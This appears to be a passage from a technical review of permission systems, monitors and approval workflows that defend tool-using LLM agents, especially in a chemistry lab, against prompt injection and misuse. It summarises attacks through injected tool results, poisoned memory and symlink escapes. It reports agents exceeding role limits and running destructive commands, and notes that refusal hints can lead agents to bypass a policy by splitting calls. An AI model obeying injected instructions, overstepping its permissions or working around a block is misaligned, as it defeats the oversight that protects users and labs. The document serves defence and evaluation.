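Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time to see what each contributed. They tested an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B on 800 ASB cases that combined injected tool results with poisoned memory.

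| Version | Attack success | Task success under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| No checks on where arguments came from | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| No permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| A model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

Attacks succeeded almost five times as often when ToolFence checked which tool the agent called but not the call's arguments. The argument checks added almost no running time and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. A group that approves tools by name alone would probably have a similar gap in protection.

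The gap between 5.1% and 7.0% is much less persuasive, since it amounts to about 15 cases out of 800. The doubled running time is a stronger argument against using a model to judge every call.

Task success under attack rose with ToolFence because an agent diverted by an attacker often fails to finish the user's task. With no attack, however, the same agent completed fewer ASB tasks with ToolFence (60.1%) than without it (62.3%).

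ToolFence stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with all four models tested. It did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker spreads a plausible story over several emails, files and search results. With Llama 3.3 70B, 38.3% of those attacks still succeeded, down from 82.1%. Li and colleagues replayed attacks that had been refined against another model, without adapting them to ToolFence. An attacker who could practise against a laboratory's own system might do better.

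Another of the ToolFence experiments is a warning about averages. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and added one kind of check at a time:

| Checks | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89.1% |
| Tool and source of arguments | 81.1% |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 41.4% |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 1.8% |

The sizes of the drops mostly reflect which calls were in the test set. The last two checks stopped 113 calls each, but the researchers had deliberately added calls of those two kinds. The results therefore don't show that checking the source of an argument hardly matters. A laboratory should report each kind of violation separately, because any average depends on how many tests of each kind the set contains.

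### How often agent teams break role limits

Prompt-injection tests measure how well an agent resists an attacker, but a team of agents can break its role limits even without one. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 210 tasks in eight areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. A typical task had four or five agents with different roles.

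For each role in a task, they divided the tools into three groups:

- **Required** tools appear in at least one valid way of doing that role's part of the job.
- **Forbidden** tools would be a serious misuse of the role. A care coordinator who delegates work to specialists, for example, might have no business opening patients' private records.
- **Unnecessary** tools are less risky, but the role doesn't need them.

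The whole set has 11,586 combinations of role and tool, of which 1,789 are required, 5,861 forbidden and 3,936 unnecessary. For each task, the tool score is

1 − min(1, 0.15*u* + 0.30*f*)

where *u* is the number of calls to unnecessary tools and *f* the number of calls to forbidden ones. Two forbidden calls and one unnecessary call give a score of 0.25, and four forbidden calls give zero. Tools that reach protected data have their own score, with the same formula.

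In every system Liu and colleagues tested, on average more than half of the agents on a task committed at least one violation. The tool scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.36 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores for tools that reach protected data were lower in every case, and fell to 0.14 for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Models that completed more of their tasks tended to break more limits.

The agents never saw the rules, and the researchers applied them only after each run, so these results don't show that enforcement failed. A single call to a harmless but unnecessary tool could also count as a violation. The tool score subtracts a penalty for each violation without dividing by the number of calls, which puts long runs at a disadvantage. That may explain part of the gap between the average scores of teams (0.64) and single agents (0.91).

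Even so, the study gives good reason to enforce roles, since agents that are only assigned job titles evidently don't stay within their roles. The three tool groups would also work well in the chemistry team's own tests. Liu and colleagues checked automatically that every tool belonged to exactly one group for each role, and that the required group matched the tools in the valid solutions. The same checks would catch a new tool that nobody had classified.

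### What 200 clean trials can show

Suppose an agent goes through 200 trials without selecting a forbidden tool. If its true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with it, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The group can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. An agent with a rate of 1.5% would still commit about 150 violations in 10,000 similar tasks. When no trial has a violation, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

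The trials also have to differ. If the group wrote 20 tasks and ran each ten times, the ten results for each task would probably be similar. In the worst case, the group would have only 20 independent trials, and the limit would be about 14%. Leong found that the margin of error around the 1.21% failure rate became 4.5 times wider when the calculation accounted for similarities among trials with the same model.

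This calculation suits a model's choices, because a model may choose differently each time, but not a software filter, which applies the same rules every time. Uppala's gateway allowed no forbidden tools in 200 tasks per model, but an estimate that it fails up to 1.5% of the time would be misleading. If its labels and code are right, it will keep refusing forbidden calls. If someone has mislabelled the synthesis-route program, the gateway may allow that program every time, and 200 tests of other tools won't reveal the mistake.

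Leong makes the same distinction, describing the 1,350 trials of the external monitor as a test of whether the checks work as written, not an estimate of how well they would resist a determined attacker. In 750 of the trials, the monitor rejected a forged or altered record before any model ran. The most useful trials were probably the 34 attempts to escape through symbolic links (shortcuts from one folder to another), because a filter that checked only the text of the path would have allowed them.

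Each kind of fault in a filter needs its own test:

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The synthesis-route program has level 1 | Have a second person label the tools independently, and compare |
| Wrong role | The reactor operator can call the route program | Try every combination of role and tool |
| Faulty condition | The rule is in °C but the request is in kelvin | Try values on both sides of each limit, missing values and other units |
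| Unguarded route | A script contacts the results server directly | Attempt the same forbidden action by every known route |
| Outdated decision | A withdrawn permission still works | Withdraw a permission during a task and repeat the call |

The chemistry group's original ten tools, four roles and three clearance levels make only 120 combinations, so a script can test them all. Someone first has to write down which combinations should be allowed, without copying the answers from the policy. Otherwise the script will only check whether the software follows the policy, including any mistakes in it.

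Testers need more imagination to look for routes that the permission checks don't cover. For example, users can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues note that the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent. A test that used only external tools would miss this gap.

Many systems need both kinds of test. ToolFence's software checks are fixed, but a language model writes the permissions they enforce. The group could test the checks with a script, then estimate from many different tasks how often the model writes overly broad permissions.

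### Tests on scientific tools

Several studies have tested safeguards on scientific tools, but they measured other things:

- Swaminathan and colleagues used SciSafetyBench to see whether a model could recognise dangerous calls and sequences.
- Cai and colleagues' 37 physics tasks measured how well agents use instruments, with every action approved automatically.
- The 1,932 scripts that Wang and colleagues ran against their trapped-ion filter tested hardware limits.
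- Metere's fluid simulations tested whether a gate would block oversized jobs and other forbidden launches on a computing cluster.

None of these four gives agents different roles or clearances for scientific tools and then measures both violations and completed work. The closest tests are in medicine. Liu and colleagues included 30 healthcare tasks, and Siu and colleagues repeated their experiment with 45 pairs of requests in a simulated hospital. When given the relevant information about authority, the models passed 39% to 64% of the hospital pairs, depending on the type of attack. These tests involved records and messages, so they are most relevant to laboratories that handle patient data.

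### A minimal test plan

A laboratory can learn a good deal from a small test of its own. The chemistry group could do the following:

1. **Write the scoring rules.** For each role, sort the tools into required, unnecessary and forbidden. Decide whether reading confidential data counts as a violation, and don't change the rules after seeing the results.
2. **Test the filter without a model.** Run all 120 combinations of tool, role and clearance. Then test the argument limits, expired tokens and users from the wrong project.
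3. **Look for ways around it.** Try to reach the results server, the job scheduler and the reactor from a script, a command line and another agent.
4. **Write 60 different tasks.** Base them on real work, and give each one its own attack. Include attacks that change only an argument, and pair some tasks with an almost identical request that the agent should decline.
5. **Run each task four ways**, with and without the permissions, and with and without the attack. Use a simulated reactor and made-up data, because the undefended agent may do real damage.
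6. **Report the counts.** Give the attempted and completed violations of each kind, the successful attacks, the finished tasks and the needed calls that the filter refused.
7. **Check the log.** Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person and within what that person delegated. Pick 20 calls and see whether someone who didn't run the test can trace them.

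Four versions of each of the 60 tasks make 240 runs, which is manageable for short tasks. If all 60 attacks fail with the permissions on, the group can be 95% confident that similar attacks would succeed less than about 5% of the time, provided the attacks differ from one another. That limit might be good enough for an agent that searches the literature. For the reactor, the group should keep requiring a person's approval and rely on the independent cutoff, since a 5% chance of overheating a flask is far too high.

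## The cost to usefulness and how to reduce it

The test plan counts the needed calls that the filter refused, because people find ways around a permission system that obstructs their work. Wrongful refusals are one of five costs:

| Cost | Example in the chemistry group |
|---|---|
| False denials | The filter refuses a calculation that runs slightly over its limit |
| Undiscovered tools | The agent gives up because it never learned that a suitable tool exists |
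| Waiting for approval | The reactor stands idle overnight until a chemist answers a request |
| Added computation | The agent spends extra steps and model time on checks |
| Policy labour | Someone spends a week writing and correcting rules |

Added computation is usually the smallest drawback of permission checks. A gateway check takes milliseconds, although ToolFence, which also calls a language model, nearly doubled the running time.

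### How small refusal rates add up

Suppose the filter wrongly refuses 2% of needed calls and a task needs 50 calls. If the refusals are independent, the share of tasks that meet none is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

A refusal doesn't have to end the task, though. If *f* is the wrongful refusal rate, *n* the number of needed calls and *r* the share of refusals after which the agent finds another permitted way, then the share of tasks that refusals don't stop is

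(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

For a task with 50 calls, this gives:

| Wrongful refusals | Refusals the agent recovers from | Tasks that refusals don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 36% |
| 1% | None | 61% |
| 2% | Half | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 90% |

Recovering from nine in ten refusals helps as much as cutting the refusal rate to 0.2%, and may be much easier. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much work gets done.

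In practice, refusals are correlated. If a role lacks a tool that one kind of task needs, the filter refuses every call to that tool, and retrying won't help. In the extreme case, all the refusals would fall on 2% of tasks, making those tasks impossible while the rest ran normally. A group should therefore report how many tasks had a call refused and how many of those still finished.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, instead of a person, reviews the coding agent's riskier actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 18% of 50-call tasks would have at least one harmless action blocked.

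When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer approach rather than get around the restriction. According to Anthropic, a wrongful block then usually leads to one retry, though the article doesn't measure how often the retry works. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the decision to a person. The reviewing model also failed to block 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone too far, so it can reduce interruptions but does not replace fixed rules on a reactor.

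### What a refusal should tell the agent

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, reran 70 prompt-injection cases with three kinds of refusal:

| Refusal message | User's task completed | Completed after a refusal | Refused more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains which condition failed | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
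| None | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The last two columns cover only the cases where the system refused a call. The sample is small, and the difference between 60.0% and 52.9% is five cases. No attack succeeded when the agent got an explanation, so the explanations didn't help the attackers here.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. Five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks with no guard, 68.9% when the guard's refusal message stated only that the call hadn't run, and 70.9% when the message named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

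That gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. The effect on the agents' behavior is clearer. Explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because many of the refused actions should never have happened.

*From Denial to Detour* (2026) warns that when a policy blocks an agent's action, a hint suited to a technical fault can lead the agent to bypass the policy.

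If an agent submits 140 molecules to the toxicity predictor, which accepts at most 100 per call, the refusal message could suggest splitting them into two calls. That would be useful if the group set the limit to keep each calculation short, but it would help the agent bypass the limit if the group wanted to restrict large-scale screening for toxic compounds. The message should state the limit and who can change it, and suggest splitting the call only if the policy's author has approved that.

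Software can also look for a permitted version of the refused call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by the value of an argument and found an acceptable change for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the suggestions, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped. In chemistry, a permitted value may also be useless. If a reaction needs 95 °C but the suggested value is 80 °C, accepting it would mean running a different experiment.

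### Roles that don't fit the task

The worst possible role contains no tools. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, measured what that costs in chemistry. Their Crucible Bench has 1,078 tasks, from designing molecules to interpreting spectra, and 75 chemistry tools. They tested 14 models with the tools, then repeated the tasks with all tool calls disabled. Every model did substantially worse. These are five of the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

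| Model | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.545 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.540 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.404 | 0.129 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.306 | 0.153 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.302 | 0.148 |

Removing tools lowered the scores of all 14 models by about half to two thirds. The stronger models generally lost more points, so the gap between models also narrowed.

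A small part of the loss followed automatically from how some tasks were scored. In 50 tasks, the agent had to find good reaction conditions by running experiments from a recorded dataset, and it scored zero for conditions it hadn't tested. Another 20 tasks graded the files from a simulation. Together, these 70 tasks could account for at most about 0.03 of GLM-5.3's 0.31 drop.

These results come from an extreme case, so they don't show how much a well-fitted role would reduce an agent's usefulness. The agents lost even their general tools for running Python and handling files, whereas the computational chemist in the example group loses access to the reactor but keeps everything it needs for the phenol calculation. Liu and colleagues didn't test anything in between, such as removing only the tools that a task doesn't use.

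An experiment by Sankar and colleagues more closely resembles a real mistake in a role's permissions. In seven simulated applications, they let agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom application, where tasks rarely require changes, it stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the other applications, the read-only permissions made the protection look better than it was, because they blocked malicious changes along with legitimate ones.

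### The labour of writing policy

Fitting permissions closely to the work takes time. For the customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules took up 583 lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.

The proofs guarantee that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are correct. Two of the 45 rules were stricter than the written policy they came from. They accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls, or almost 10%.

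Ma and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work. For each tool call, a model answers five fixed questions, such as whether the arguments follow from the user's request. Eight general rules then determine the outcome, and any call they don't cover is refused. The same rules were used for simulated tasks in banking, travel, shopping, programming and other areas.

The general rules saved labour, but with one of the models, MiniMax-M2.7, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62.8% to 53.9%, and in shopping it fell from 31.4% to 16.7%. The five answers also come from a model, so they can be wrong. In a laboratory, general rules seem reasonable for literature searches and routine analysis, but the reactor and the synthesis-route program should have rules that a person has written specifically for them.

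### Tools the agent has to find

A short tool list saves space in the model's context but can hide something the task needs. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested one way to deal with this, a system called Skilder. They work for the company that built it, and their tests used simulated tools and a simulated version of its permission checks. It works as follows:

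1. The agent starts with four general tools and asks for a list of the roles it may use in this session.
2. It picks a role and receives that role's instructions and tools.
3. If the task changes, it can add another role from the list.
4. The server refuses calls to any tool outside the roles the agent has picked.

They compared Skilder with a flat list of all tools and with a coordinator that hands work to specialist agents. Six models tried 13 customer-service tasks, such as refunds and fraud checks:

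| Type of task | Flat list | Specialist agents | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 95.4% passed | 87.9% | 82.5% |
| Work that crosses roles | 75.0% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Following company procedure | 68.9% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| Staying within authority | 31.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% |

The flat list's score of 31.3% is too low. The scoring automatically failed every run of one task because the agent could see administrators' tools, even though the agents behaved safely in 35 of the 60 runs. Counting those 35 runs as passes would raise the score to about 46%.

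The violations were still serious. In that task, a user pressed the agent to delete accounts, and agents with the flat list ran a destructive command in 23 of 60 runs. Specialist agents did so in three runs when the coordinator could reach all of them, and in none when it could reach only the permitted ones. No forbidden call ran under Skilder, because the server refuses them.

Skilder's lower score on ordinary work came mostly from two models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to complete the steps for finding tools. The other four models passed 157 of 160 runs with Skilder and 159 with the flat list. But even a strong model could overlook a role. When one message called for both billing and support tools, GPT-5.5 passed all ten runs with the flat list, seven with Skilder and one with specialist agents.

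Stettler and colleagues attribute those failures to planning, since Skilder hadn't blocked any legitimate tool. The failures therefore wouldn't appear in a log of refusals. To detect this loss of usefulness, a group has to compare task completion with and without the role system, as in the test plan's four versions of each task.

One of the procedure tasks shows that a refusal can help an agent complete its task. Agents had to offer a customer two other remedies before a refund. With the flat list and no check on the order of steps, they completed 20 of 30 runs and paid refunds too early in nine. With a check that refused early refunds, they completed 27. The check blocked early refunds in eight runs, and in six of those the agent went back and finished properly.

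Skilder also saves computation when there are many tools. With around 30 tools, a simple customer lookup used about as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) with Skilder as with the flat list. With 225 tools, it used 9,084 tokens with Skilder and 51,330 with the flat list. These figures come from single runs with one model, without the caching that reduces the computation needed to reuse a long, unchanging tool list. The chemistry group, with 11 tools, would save nothing, but a group that adopted ToolRosella's 1,580 tools might save a great deal.

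### When approval becomes a habit

Asking a person first takes time, and people often approve requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approved them without checking.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

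The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a chemist might be more careful with her own reactor. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own product. But even if chemists caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

Other studies of software work describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information, for example naming a script without showing what it would do.

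None of this evidence comes from scientists approving instrument commands, so nobody knows whether they do better. A laboratory could test this on a simulated instrument by mixing an occasional bad request in with the real ones.

Users seem to read an agent's plans more carefully than its individual permission requests, which cover smaller decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

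### Planning so that fewer actions need approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, treat approval as something to measure and reduce. They count the approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks. They also calculate

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all tasks

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that an agent finishes without interrupting anyone.

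They tested four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks before every consequential action. The second tracks information with labels and asks only when an action would break a label rule. The third is FIDES, which can also hide untrusted data from the planning model. The fourth, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. With the model o3-mini, the averages were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Completed without approval (TCR@0) |
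|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Label rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Costa and colleagues found that an agent completed many fewer tasks under label rules, but they compared it with an agent that never asked permission. Many commercial agents ask before consequential actions. Label rules require less human work than those agents do, because an action that satisfies the rules needs no approval. This comparison is fair, at least where approvals exist to stop prompt injections. A group that requires approval because the agent might make a mistake would still need it.

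Prudentia reduces the number of approvals in three ways. It gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply, so the model can avoid actions that would need approval. It requires the model to justify opening untrusted data before doing so. It also lets the model request a person's endorsement of a whole document as trusted, so if an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

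With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second benchmark, in which agents commented or voted on websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, but this was a favourable case because the tasks never required the agent to read untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants, counting the actions that would have needed approval and assuming that a person would approve them. An endorsement also makes more depend on a single decision. If a chemist endorses a downloaded procedure without noticing a hidden instruction, every later step can act on that instruction.

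### Approving a campaign and setting an expiry date

When the work is repetitive, a person can approve a series of runs within set limits in advance, as the Toronto researchers did for chromatography. In the chemistry group, a chemist might approve ten heatings of one named mixture, at up to 60 °C and 40 ml, before 18:00 today. She reads one request instead of ten, and the enforcement point checks every heating against her limits.

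The Toronto researchers didn't compare this with step-by-step approval, so their campaign doesn't show how much time it saves. A mistake in the approved limits can also affect all ten runs. It might be sensible to approve the first run alone, then the other nine after seeing its result.

Permissions that expire save people the work of remembering to remove them, but they can also create new interruptions. If an agent may submit supercomputer jobs for one hour and its first job waits in the queue for three, its permission will have expired by the time it needs to submit the second. Surapani and colleagues point out that too many renewals lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" settings. A permission can also last too long and stay valid after the task is finished.

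A permission should end when the task does, with a time limit as a backup and perhaps a maximum number of uses. Surapani and colleagues recommend such controls, but their review doesn't measure how many interruptions a given expiry time causes.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow others temporarily, within a maximum set by their owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see how much of the budget a loan would use. When a loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent loses the borrowed permissions, whatever it does.

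The price per minute is

*s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

with the sum taken over the borrowed permissions. The symbols mean the following:

- *w* is the permission's power. Reading might count as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9.
- *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more permissions.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. It is 1.5 with one of these three present and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price.

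In the paper's example, an agent has to repair public software. It has already read untrusted comments, so *s* is 1.5, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write would open an outside channel and raise the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then writes for six minutes and gives both permissions back, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

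The same rules limit an attack. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent request one private code repository after another. The requests use up more and more of the budget until too little remains for a ninth, and the owner gets a single request for all 22 remaining repositories. The agent can't publish what it has read, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget limits only how much access the agent has and for how long. An agent can leak a file in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

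This is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers to illustrate the idea. They state that their short simulation isn't an empirical result. A laboratory would also need its own scale for how powerful each action is, since heating a flask and editing a notebook entry could both count as write actions.

The biggest uncertainty is whether agents would respond to the prices. The closest evidence is the test of privilege labels on ToolPrivBench, in which Qwen3.5-397B responded much better to labels with an explicit instruction than to labels alone. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that get no information, an instruction, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget. If only the enforced budget makes a difference, a group could keep the budgets and expiry times and drop the prices.
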